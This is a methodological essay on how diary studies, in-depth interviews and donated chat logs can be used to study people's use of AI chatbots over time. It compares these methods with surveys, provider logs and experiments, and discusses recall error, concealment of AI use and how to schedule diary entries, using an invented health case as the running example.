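# Diary studies and in-depth interviews for studying how people use AI over time

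## What diaries and interviews can show about AI use

In a diary study, participants repeatedly record their own experiences close to the time they happen, usually over days or weeks. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), they mostly record sessions with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Doubao. In each record, called an entry, the participant notes what they asked, where they were, and perhaps what they did with the answer. An in-depth interview is a long interview with open questions and a flexible guide, so the interviewer can follow up on unexpected replies. Many studies combine the two methods. Participants first keep a diary, and the interviewer then bases the questions for a closing interview, called the exit interview, on what each person wrote.

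Both methods are much older than chatbots. They matter for AI because a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind a chatbot, has no single use. People may ask it about a cover letter, a tax form or a rash, and its developer cannot tell in advance which. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by academic economists and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put the number of weekly users at 700 million by July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults. Surveys, stored conversations and experiments each answer some questions about these people better than a diary can, so diaries and interviews are worth their considerable cost only for the questions that remain.

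### Where the methods come from

In *The Diary*, the sociologists Zimmerman and Wieder (1977) described this combination as the "diary-interview method". They were studying the counter-culture of the early 1970s and would have preferred to observe it in person. But its activities followed no timetable and ran into the night, and the two academics were on average ten or more years older than the people involved. Interviews alone had not worked either, partly because the researchers were "uncertain of the right questions to ask".

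Zimmerman and Wieder asked people to log their activities for seven days, following the formula "Who/What/When/Where/How?". Two researchers read each log and wrote questions, and one of them then interviewed the diarist. A diary of five or ten pages often produced more than 100 questions, and an interview could last five hours. Participants first recorded their own lives and then explained in the interview whether an event was typical, what else they might have done, and what others would have thought. Zimmerman and Wieder considered the diary weak evidence without the interview, because the level of detail varied a good deal and diarists could have made things up. Diarists also left out what seemed too ordinary to mention. Nobody recorded a trip to the toilet, although the instructions asked for mundane events. Someone who opens a chatbot a dozen times a day may come to leave that out too.

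Psychologists were developing a different kind of diary at about the same time. Suzanne Prescott created the experience sampling method as a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, with help from her adviser, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. By 1977 the two had published a study of adolescents with Reed Larson, a fellow student. Participants receive signals during the day, ideally at unpredictable times, and each time answer the same short questions about what they are doing and how they feel. The answers are less detailed than a written narrative, but researchers can count and compare them.

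In *Diary Methods*, Bolger, Davis and Rafaeli (2003, *Annual Review of Psychology*) reviewed diary research in psychology. They urged researchers to pay more attention to how people change relative to their own earlier behaviour, and less to differences between people. They also saw an opportunity to use diaries to study major events and transitions. Most diary research in psychology collects numbers. A study of AI use can combine a few fixed questions, such as "Did you check the answer anywhere else?", with a box for free text. Participants may write entries after a defined event, on a timetable, or when the researcher signals them.

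### Why AI use needs study over time

Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by the quarter in which they signed up and tracked the number of messages per active user in each group. The number rose in every group, which they attributed to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for abilities the models already had. Message counts alone cannot separate these explanations from each other or from a third possibility, that lighter users left, which would raise the average among those who stayed even if no one changed their habits. An interviewer who has a participant's diary entries from the first and sixth weeks can ask what changed.

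The product also changes while people are using it. Between its launch in late 2022 and September 2025, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, and OpenAI made further updates to the models and to the standing instructions that accompany every user's message. Two diary entries written two weeks apart may therefore describe different products under the same name. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) uses 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 to study how model releases shape people's perceptions of chatbots. But those posts come only from people who chose to react in public. A diary study that spans a release can also record the experiences of quieter users before and after it.

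Users' own circumstances also change. A patient with a worrying symptom and no appointment wants something different from a chatbot than the same patient a month later, with a diagnosis and medication. Habits across whole populations are changing quickly too. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports polls in which the share of US adults who use AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Two polls like these show that the share grew, but not what led any one person to start using AI that often, or whether some people started and stopped in between.

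### One symptom, several kinds of evidence

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman notices one evening that two of her toes have gone numb. She asks a chatbot on her phone what the cause might be, reads the answer and goes to sleep. Nine days later she calls her doctor. What could a researcher learn about her from each kind of evidence?

**Surveys** can measure how common her behaviour is, which diary studies cannot. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in late June 2026 with a panel that represents the whole adult population. A quarter said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and 34% for at least one of the eight health reasons listed. Among adults under 30, 44% use chatbots for health,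 compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over.

The survey's questions limit what it can show. Respondents chose from eight reasons that the researchers had written, and were asked only whether they "ever" use chatbots in that way, so someone who did so once last year counts the same as someone who does so every night. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful, but a patient whom a chatbot had wrongly reassured could sincerely give that answer. Surveys can also reveal differences without explaining them. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that fewer than half of workers within most occupations and tasks use generative AI, so people who do nearly the same work differ a great deal in whether they use it. Interviewers can ask them why.

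**Provider chat logs**, the stored conversations between users and chatbots, cover many conversations and show their topics. Chatterji and colleagues had an LLM sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, so that no person read them, and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up about 77%. Practical guidance includes health, which shares a category with fitness, beauty and self-care. The sample omits people who were not logged in, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had refused to share their messages for training, and conversations that users had deleted. Omitting deleted conversations could matter for health, since 18% of the adults in the Pew survey use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. OpenAI now updates its figures regularly, and as of the October update, its *Signals individual data* ran to September 2026.

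In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, from January 2026. Software removed names and other identifying details, an LLM summarized each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations into 12 kinds of intent. Nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms, test results or conditions, or those of someone close to them. About a third of the symptom conversations dealt with a new or unexpected symptom. Personal questions rose in the evening and at night and were more common on phones than on desktop computers. In one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions, the user was asking for someone else, such as a child or a parent.

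All of this fits the woman well, but if she typed "what causes numb toes" without mentioning that the toes were hers, the classifier would probably have filed the question under general health information, the largest category at over 40%. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept this and treat their share of personal questions as a lower bound. They also say that they see queries and not outcomes, so the nine days do not appear in their data.

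Outsiders also have to take such figures largely on trust. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel of Stanford says of the companies' reporting in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, an article by the journalist Eileen Guo. Reuel leads the AI Observatory, a public platform for data on AI use, with Shayne Longpre, a recent doctoral graduate of the MIT Media Lab. The Observatory pools 24,521 conversations that users had agreed to share, taken from seven existing datasets and covering 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025. This evidence is independent, but the sample is small compared with Copilot's, and people who consent to share their chats may well ask different things from those who don't.

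Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the closest thing to a provider's reply, though it does not mention the Observatory. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each ran their own study on roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic concedes that analyses by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions". The outside groups chose their own questions and were free to publish inconvenient findings, but Anthropic kept the right to review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

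This partly answers the complaint, but the groups saw only categories and percentages that Claude had produced, not the conversations. Anthropic says a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, which are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. Some questions that worked on WildChat, a public set of conversations, went wrong on real Claude traffic. OpenAI validated its classifiers on WildChat, so a similar doubt applies to them.

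David Deming, a co-author of OpenAI's paper, says the usage studies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree far more than they differ. That is somewhat reassuring, although each company decided what to release. The OpenAI paper also reports one large gap, in programming, which accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Different users and different ways of counting explain part of that gap.

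**Experiments** can test whether the chatbot made any difference, which neither surveys nor logs can settle. The woman might have waited nine days even without it. Researchers randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to manage as they normally would. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in what they go on to do is the effect of the chatbot. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite one such study, by Bean and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2026), in which people with help from an LLM sometimes did no better than a control group at identifying conditions and choosing what to do. That result applies to the models in the trial, and newer ones may do better. Experiments also often lose some realism when participants work on tasks set by the researchers, since people worry less about someone else's symptoms than their own.

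Diaries and interviews can show what happened during the nine days. Suppose the woman is already taking part in a four-week diary study when the numbness starts. That evening she records the time and place and writes that she asked the chatbot because a cousin has diabetes. She adds that it listed several causes and advised her to see a doctor if the numbness persisted, and that she felt calmer. Three days later she writes that she asked again, this time whether new shoes could be responsible, and that the answer settled the matter for her. In the exit interview, the researcher reads the first entry aloud and asks how many days she had understood "persisted" to mean.

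The researcher can also ask about what did not happen. Once Zimmerman and Wieder knew the usual course of events in the group, they could spot an expected event that was missing from a diary and ask why. Here the missing event is a call to the surgery on the second morning. She may not have called because the receptionist had been short with her in the spring. That reason is not one of Pew's eight, and she probably would not have typed it into the chatbot.

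Providers' reports give especially little of this sort of detail. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 public documents from six AI developers. None reported the type of place where people use the systems, such as home, office or street, or whether people use them alone or in a group. Every document treated a single system at a time, although a person may well use several. When the documents gave reasons for use, they mostly described benefits that users found afterwards, and rarely what had led people to try the system.

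Companies that have the chat logs still interview people. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers held 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which chat logs would barely show. Interviews can now also reach far more people. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with tens of thousands of Claude users, in 70 languages, during one week in December 2025. One of them, a freelancer in the United States, credited Claude with a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. The freelancer told this story once, already knowing the outcome. A diary kept at the time would also have recorded the wrong turns and the suggestions that didn't help.

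Diaries and interviews have their own obvious weakness, since they depend on what the participant reports. The woman may forget an exchange or tidy up her reasons for waiting, and keeping the diary may make her think harder about what the chatbot tells her.

### Which questions suit the methods

Asked about patients like her, the questions sort roughly as follows.

| Question | Best evidence |
|---|---|
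| What led her to ask a chatbot before a doctor? | In-depth interview |
| What did she do in the days after the answer? | Diary |
| How did her reliance on the chatbot shift during treatment? | Diary with repeated interviews |
| What did she take the advice to mean? | Exit interview, with her entry and the chat log to hand |
| Was the advice medically sound? | The chat log, with a clinician to read it |
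| How many adults ask chatbots about symptoms? | Survey of a representative sample |
| At what hours do people ask? | Provider chat logs |
| Do chatbots make people see a doctor later? | Randomised experiment |

Diaries and interviews are also a better choice than surveys when researchers cannot yet list the possible answers. A survey needs its options in advance, and interviews are a good way to find out what they should be.

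Causal questions need more care, because participants readily offer causal explanations. If a participant says the chatbot made her wait, the researcher has learned how she explains the delay and has a hypothesis that an experiment could test.

Diary studies and in-depth interviews cannot show how common a practice is. Zimmerman and Wieder recruited their diarists from their research assistants' friends and friends of friends, and all the diarists had at least some college education. The researchers considered this sample adequate for describing a way of life but acknowledged that it was far from a probability sample. Studies of AI use that recruit volunteers have the same limitation. If eight of 20 diarists asked a chatbot about a medicine before asking a pharmacist, the 40% figure describes only those 20 people, all of whom were willing to write about their chatbot use for weeks.

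The absence of a problem among participants is just as easy to misread. If one patient in ten would receive dangerous advice during a month of use, there is about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that none of 20 participants would receive it, even if they were a random sample.

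## How accurately people report their own AI use

The woman with the numb toes could misreport her chatbot use in at least four ways. By the exit interview, she may have forgotten one of her two exchanges or moved it to the wrong day. She may credit the chatbot with the theory about her new shoes, although she suggested it herself. She may believe she only looked something up, when she also asked whether she could wait. Or she may remember everything but leave some of it out because she doesn't want a researcher to know that she asked the chatbot before her doctor.

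Recall error is the difference between what happened and what a person later remembers. It includes forgetting and confusion about whose idea something was. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, such as by leaving things out. Misjudging the kind of use involves some of each. The four errors need different remedies, since asking people sooner helps them remember but doesn't make them less embarrassed.

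### Forgetting and misdating

Most chatbot sessions are hard to remember individually because they are short. *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens* (Hu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) recorded which AI services students' devices connected to over three weeks, and found that the great majority of sessions lasted only a few minutes. People who cannot recall each session tend to estimate their use from what they do in a typical week. That estimate may be about right on average but miss the untypical weeks, which are the interesting ones in a health study. People also misremember dates, and therefore the order of events, which can change what an episode means. For example, it can matter whether a patient asked the chatbot before or after ringing the surgery.

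People seem to report their chatbot use about as poorly as their use of older media. Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had measured digital media use with both self-reports and logs, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports rise and fall exactly in line with the logs, and 0 that there is no such relation. McKinley and colleagues (2025) compared self-reported AI use with up to 90 days of browsing records and found a correlation of 0.329. Some of the disagreement may come from the records, though, because a browser's history does not include conversations in a chatbot's phone app. Someone who mostly uses the app will look like a light user even if they report their use accurately.

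A correlation also misses errors that are proportionally the same for everyone. If everyone reported exactly half of their real use, the correlation would still be 1. Researchers who want to know how often people use a chatbot, and not just who uses it more, also have to look at the size of the error. In their review of earlier work, Hu and colleagues add that heavier users of a technology tend to give less reliable estimates than lighter users. This is a problem for diary studies because they attract enthusiasts.

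Hu and colleagues' participants, mostly graduate students in computer engineering, let the researchers route their internet traffic through a research server that stored the times and addresses of connections but no content. In the last week of the semester, average daily AI activity rose from roughly one hour to more than seven, but few participants reported altering their habits. The researchers conclude that students may not recognize, recall or disclose such changes. This is plausible, but the recorded activity may overstate use, because an open browser tab can exchange data with a service while nobody is reading. Also, only 18 participants gave interviews, and the interview topics the researchers list mostly concern living with the monitoring.

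People can report their AI use quite accurately when the question is simple enough and the interval is short. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed or forbade them to use AI. The researchers gave the students who were allowed to use AI a ChatGPT account whose logs they could read. About a week later, they asked the students what they had done. Permission raised the share of students using AI by 66 percentage points according to the logs and by 61 points according to the students' own reports.

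In a master's thesis at Delft, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared a survey with donated ChatGPT histories. Self-reports gave a workable idea of how much people used the tool, but tended to miss short, iterative or technical exchanges. Voncken compared groups and did not link individuals' survey answers to their own histories, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. This limits how well the findings apply to diary studies, which follow particular people.

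### Confusing one's own ideas with the AI's

People can remember a session with AI clearly and still be wrong about who contributed what. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this with 184 people in *The AI Memory Gap*. Each participant came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. They then wrote one sentence about each idea, with or without the chatbot, so AI had helped with the idea, the sentence, both or neither. A week later, participants saw these 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and had to say whether they had worked on each one and where the idea and the sentence had come from.

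Participants were worst at remembering where an idea came from when they had split the work with the AI. Compared with items they had produced entirely alone, their odds of naming the right source for an idea were 95% lower when the AI had the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the participant had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time about their unaided work (odds of 9 to 1) would be right only about 31% of the time after a 95% drop in odds (0.45 to 1). The odds fell less when the AI had helped with both steps. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

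The usual explanation in psychology is that people infer a memory's source from how vivid it is and from what they recall of where they were and how much effort they made. When those clues are weak, they go by how familiar or easy the memory feels. A chatbot's suggestions fit the user's situation and read smoothly, and the user often edits them, so they can later feel like the user's own.

Participants in the experiment had no personal stake in the problems, and a patient may well remember ideas about their own body better. But in most ordinary health conversations, both the patient and the chatbot contribute ideas. For example, a patient might suspect one cause, hear two more from the chatbot, and leave believing one of them. An interview weeks later is therefore a poor way to find out whether the chatbot introduced an idea, and the patient's confidence is weak evidence that they remember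 its source correctly.

### Misjudging the kind of use

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compared what people think they ask chatbots for with what they actually ask. They studied personal questions without a factual answer, which they sorted into eight roles for the chatbot. In four roles, the user wants a verdict or a finished product: an interpretation of someone's behaviour, a judgment, a decision, or a message to send. In the other four, the user wants help with their own thinking, such as several possible interpretations, a list of considerations, some options, or edits to a draft.

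The researchers asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude to identify the roles they had used and rank them by frequency. They then had an LLM classify each person's chat history. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing among eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers.

Participants were more likely to underreport asking the chatbot for verdicts than using it as a thinking aid. When a verdict-seeking role was among a person's three most common uses in the logs, they ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for thinking-aid roles. Across the whole group, asking the chatbot to make a decision ranked third in the self-reports but first in the logs, while asking it to lay out considerations ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the logs. Restricting the comparison to the previous six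 months, the period participants had been asked to reflect on, hardly changed these results, so simple forgetting is a less likely explanation.

Part of the gap may still come from definitions. The researchers explained the two kinds of use to participants with phrases like "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather see themselves in the second. The classifier is also imperfect. It gave each message a single role, and its labels matched those of two human experts only 72% and 74% of the time. After seeing their own histories analysed, 51 of 52 participants called the analysis accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. But disputing charts about oneself takes some confidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

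Contractor and Reyes found the same pattern in a much simpler setting. In the logs, 56% of the students who could use AI had asked it to explain concepts, 29% to draft text and 23% to edit. In the students' own reports a week later, the figures were 46%, 17% and 14%. The reported figure was about a sixth lower than the logged one for explaining, and about two fifths lower for drafting and editing. Forgetting alone does not easily explain why the gap was so much larger for drafting than for explaining. Students may have played down the less creditable use, or the LLM that sorted the logs may have counted some requests as drafting that students did not.

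People sometimes use AI without knowing it. Hu and colleagues found far more traffic to Gemini than to any other tool on the most active devices, because they had counted connections to Google, whose search results now include AI-written summaries. They therefore left Gemini out of their totals. A patient who types a symptom into Google and reads the summary at the top may sincerely report not having asked an AI.

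People also misjudge what a session did for them. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group on a knowledge test straight after studying, but they rated their own knowledge no higher. Researchers should therefore report answers to diary questions such as "Did this help you understand?" as records of how the session felt.

### Concealment

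Researchers have studied concealment of AI use most among students. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 University of Chicago students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI themselves, and about 90% said their peers did. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas said the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for others' use was four to five days.

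This method is called indirect questioning. People who are ashamed of a habit have no reason to hide that their friends have it. The University of Chicago points out that every student is somebody else's peer, so the figures for students' own use and their peers' use should agree on average. The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, and most cited shame and worries about seeming unable to do the work. Imas thinks the true figure is much closer to 90% than to 60%, but acknowledges that nobody has data on the students' actual use.

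The gap could also arise because students overestimate their peers' AI use. The Hechinger Report notes that AI use is easy to see on campus, on laptop screens and in conversation. Students who write their essays unaided are much less noticeable. Students also tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex. Psychologists call such mistakes about other people's private behaviour pluralistic ignorance, which Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* traces back to the social psychologist Floyd Allport. The 98 students' answers cannot settle the matter, because they were theories about a gap, not admissions about their own behaviour.

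The wording of the question may have added to the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the 90% were students who believed that the average student on campus uses AI. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student does, and every honest, well-informed student would answer yes. On that reading, the 90% is not an estimate of how many students use AI. This objection does not apply to the answers about days per week, which were also far apart, so some combination of shame and overestimation probably still contributed. The study cannot show how much each contributed.

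Another method, the list experiment, doesn't ask about peers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used one with workers on Prolific, a platform where people take part in studies for pay. Some workers saw three harmless statements and reported how many were true of them, but not which ones. Others did the same with a fourth statement added, which said they had used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. If, for example, the first group averaged 1.20 true statements and the second 1.34, the fourth statement would be true of about 14% of people.

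The estimate was 14.2%, compared with 11.3% among workers who answered the question directly, and the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT histories from 408 other workers suggest that both figures are too low, although their closeness alone would suggest that workers had little to hide. The researchers matched these histories to the studies the workers had completed and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, and about 63% of the survey sample used it weekly. If the weekly users in the survey behaved like the 408, roughly 43% of the whole sample (0.63 × 0.684) should have said yes, even if nobody else had used it for a study.

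Concealment is only one possible explanation for the difference. The 408 workers had completed about 1,750 studies each on average, and ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of them, so many may have forgotten using it. With that many studies per person, a few classifier errors would also be enough to wrongly count someone as having ever used it. Of the 408, 13.5% had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their studies, which is close to the share who admitted using it in the survey, so perhaps people interpret "have you ever used it" as "do you use it".

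Concealment seems stronger where AI use breaks a rule. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and concluded that students hide cheating with AI when asked directly. The workers on Prolific were asked about any help from AI, allowed or not. But people sometimes report more rule-breaking than observers do. Contractor and Reyes checked whether access to AI had led students to break the rules of the first, closed-book test. The estimated increase was 9.6 percentage points based on the students' own reports and 5.6 based on reports from the supervisors in the room.

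The bias can also lead people to overstate their AI use. Imas points out on the Chicago Booth Review podcast that employees would have reason to exaggerate their use if their workplace wants them to use AI. Researchers have to consider whom each answer would please. Patients recruited by a doctor who dislikes chatbots may hide their chatbot use, and patients testing a hospital's own chatbot may report using it more than they do.

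*The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of the evidence on social desirability bias, warns that techniques that promise secrecy can fail by confusing people or by making a question seem more sensitive. Imas adds that hiding someone's answer from the researcher does not help much when the person would rather not admit the behaviour to themselves.

### What a same-day diary repairs

A diary entry written the same evening should reduce forgetting a good deal, and dated entries also preserve the order of events. None of the comparisons above tested a same-day diary against logs, so the size of the gain can only be inferred. The gain also depends on participants writing the entry when they say they did and noticing that there was something to record.

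A diary can reduce confusion about whether an idea came from the person or the AI if the entry includes a question about it. A patient can write on the first evening, "I thought it might be my shoes before I asked." Three weeks later, according to Zindulka and colleagues, that patient may not be able to tell whose idea it was and will probably feel sure anyway.

Diaries do little to correct people's misjudgments about what they use AI for. Someone who thinks of their questions as "getting a second opinion" will tick that box the same evening just as readily as a month later. Participants can paste in the questions they typed so that the researcher classifies the use instead.

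People can still conceal their AI use in a diary, and keeping one may even encourage this, because participants know that somebody will read every entry. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) analyses journals in which students at the Politecnico di Milano recorded how they used AI for their assignments. The course had taught that experimenting with AI was acceptable as long as students reported it. The paper nevertheless treats the journals with caution, because students wrote them while their work was being evaluated and so described what they thought was acceptable use. Some journals were highly detailed and others generic. Patients are not writing for a grade, but many will want to look sensible to the clinic that treats them.

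### Checking a diary against donated chat logs

In data donation, participants export their own chat logs and give researchers either the logs or results computed from them. It is the most direct check on a diary, because the log holds the words that the participant typed. The procedure usually runs like this:

1. The researchers check that a person is eligible and explain what will happen to their conversations.
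2. The participant asks the chatbot's provider for a copy of their data. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental effects of chatbots, includes instructions for ChatGPT: open Settings, choose Data Controls, and click Export Data. ChatGPT then emails a link to a compressed folder, in which a file called conversations.json holds the chats. The email may take a while, so Cheng and colleagues asked people to come back the next day or a few days later.
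3. The participant opens the file with the researchers' software. A full export contains more than conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), for which 300 people donated their data, lists the user's name, phone number and email address, ratings of the chatbot's answers, and uploaded files and images. Only the conversations were compulsory there.
4. The software processes the file, ideally on the participant's own device, and the participant looks through the result. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of the companion service Character.AI, participants used a browser extension that let them black out sensitive passages before they submitted anything.
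5. The participant uploads what is left, or keeps it and withdraws.

"Local processing" can still involve sending data to an outside company. Cheng and colleagues' tool read the file in the participant's browser, but then sent the conversation text through the researchers' server to Google's Gemini for labelling. The server did not store the text, and the researchers told participants about the transfer twice. The *GPTFootprint* participants counted their queries in a notebook on Google Colab, which normally runs on Google's machines. In a health study, either arrangement would send patients' questions about their symptoms to an outside company that may not be the chatbot's provider, and the consent form has to say so.

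What the researchers receive decides which errors they can detect.

| Researchers receive | Example | Good for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of queries | *GPTFootprint* | Checking how much people use a chatbot | Anything about topics or purposes |
| Labels and times | Cheng and colleagues | Matching entries to sessions and comparing kinds of use | Checking whether a label is right |
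| Text with passages removed | *The Rise of AI Companions* | Reading most of the exchange | Knowing what the participant took out |
| Full conversations | *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Judging the chatbot's advice as well as the question | Learning what the participant did next |

When the log and the diary both record times, a researcher can identify which sessions appear in both, only in the log, or only in the diary. The participant may have forgotten a session that is only in the log, found it too trivial to record, or preferred not to mention it, and the researcher can ask about it tactfully in the exit interview. A session that is only in the diary often means that the participant was using a different tool.

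A donated chat history may not match one person's AI use, because people often use more than one service. Of the Prolific workers who donated ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% said they used another AI service more than once a month. People may also have two accounts or share one with a partner. Participants can also leave conversations out. Cheng and colleagues intended participants to upload everything but acknowledge that some could have avoided doing so, and deleting an embarrassing chat before requesting the export may well remove it from the donation. Exports don't record why someone asked or what they did afterwards.

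Recruitment is the other difficulty. Of 932 people on Prolific who started the screening survey by Cheng and colleagues, 139 were eligible and 52 finished. Most of the others were ineligible because participants had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal questions and have more than 50 past conversations. Willingness is better measured by the 37% of eligible people who finished, though some of the other 87 may have wanted to take part and lost patience with exporting their chats. At the same rates, a study that needs 20 donors would have to screen about 360 people to find about 54 eligible ones. Prolific's workers are used to online tasks, so older or sicker participants may well donate less often.

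People who donate their chat logs differ from those who decline. *The Rise of AI Companions* compared 237 donors with participants who had declined. Donors had used the chatbot for longer, disclosed more about themselves to it, and were more often single. People who used it most intensively, and people with higher well-being, were less likely to donate. The paper corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates how likely each person is to donate and then adjusts the main analysis. A diary study with 20 participants is too small for such a model, but the researcher can compare the diary entries of donors and non-donors. If non-donors wrote fewer entries, or mentioned no medical questions, the donors' accuracy in reporting their use may not apply to them.

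## Choosing when, how often and what participants record

Same-day entries reduce recall error only if participants know when to write them. Researchers can tie entries to events ("after each chat"), to the clock ("every evening at six") or to a signal, such as a text message sent at an unpredictable time. All three methods are awkward for AI use because it is frequent, often lasts only a few minutes, and increasingly happens inside search engines and office software, where people may not notice it.

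### Entries after an event

Event-based entries give the most detail about single conversations because participants can write while the exchange is still on screen. But the diary becomes more work the more someone uses AI. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people who regularly used at least two chatbots to submit an entry every time they used one. To limit the work, they ran the diary for only four days and cut the form to six quick choices and three follow-up questions. They received 129 entries, or just over three per person per day. That seems low for a group of mostly engineers, designers and graduate students, one of whom spent more than 10 dollars a day on AI. Participants may have merged several exchanges into one entry or skipped trivial ones.

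When participants record a narrower kind of event, the form can be longer. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support. For two weeks, participants answered about a dozen questions within a few hours of each such conversation. They submitted 92 entries, fewer than four per person on average, and 75 chat transcripts, which were optional to share.

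Volpato and colleagues required at least three entries but accepted participants who used AI for emotional support as little as once a week. Someone at that minimum would have two such conversations in two weeks, and could reach three entries only by having an extra one. Researchers who want to observe ordinary use should accept "no chats this week" as a complete answer.

Event-based entries also miss any use that the participant does not count as an event, such as reading the AI summary above some search results. These summaries are hard to avoid. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked one group to add "-ai" to every Google query to keep AI out of their searches, and checked the group's screenshots.

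In a health study, it is better to define the event by the patient's purpose, such as "each time you look for information or advice about your health, wherever you look". The patient then doesn't have to know whether an answer came from AI, because the researcher can usually tell from a screenshot. This produces more entries, including some that have nothing to do with AI, but those are a useful comparison because they show what the same patient does without a chatbot.

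### Entries at a fixed time

Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues (2024), in *If the Machine Is As Good As Me*, asked participants to report on a fixed schedule. The participants were 21 young professionals on a master's-level course who were preparing an industry report. At 6 p.m. on each of ten weekdays, the researchers sent them a link to a survey about that day's ChatGPT use, and each survey closed after 24 hours. Participants used the free version from 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5, so their opinions of its output are now mainly of historical interest, but the study's design has dated much less.

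Daily entries also record non-use, which is their main strength. Of the 182 entries, 86 reported using ChatGPT. In the other 96, participants said what they had mostly worked on and why they had not used ChatGPT. With event-based entries alone, the researchers could not have told a day without ChatGPT from a day when someone forgot to fill in the diary. In a health study, the days when a patient felt unwell and asked nobody about it may matter as much as the patient's chats with AI.

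Researchers lose this advantage if they also require daily use. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) required 20 newcomers to spend a week using Social.AI, a social platform on which the other users are AI agents. Participants described their motives and emotions in a daily log, but the logs cannot show whether anyone would have come back without being required to.

Fixed times have other drawbacks. Participants may merge several short sessions into one account by the evening, and a long response window makes the dates uncertain. If one of Kobiella's participants answered "Did you use ChatGPT today?" at noon the next day, it would be unclear which day they meant. Putting the date in the question removes that ambiguity.

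Researchers can also combine the two kinds of entry. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants used Be My AI, a tool that answers questions about images, for ten days. They sent a brief description and a link for each interaction, and answered a few broader questions at the end of the day. The link saves typing, and the evening questions leave time for reflection. For most studies of health chatbots, I would use a short form after each event and one evening question to catch anything missed.

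### Entries on a signal

Signals that prompt participants to record suit states that change within hours, such as mood. *A qualitative approach to guide choices for designing a diary study* (Janssens, Bos and colleagues, 2018) reports how 47 experienced diary researchers explained their designs. Those who sent signals at random times mostly wanted to stop participants from anticipating them and changing their behaviour. Many had used a semi-random design, sending each signal at a random moment within a set window to spread the signals over the day. Those who preferred fixed times mentioned a lighter burden on participants, better adherence and evenly spaced data, which some statistical methods need.

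Random signals rarely arrive during something as brief as a chatbot session. Someone who has six three-minute sessions in a 15-hour waking day uses the chatbot for 18 of 900 minutes, so each signal has a 2% chance of arriving during a session. Five signals a day for two weeks would catch one or two sessions in total. Researchers can instead ask about the time since the last signal, but participants then have to rely on memory, much as they do with a fixed schedule.

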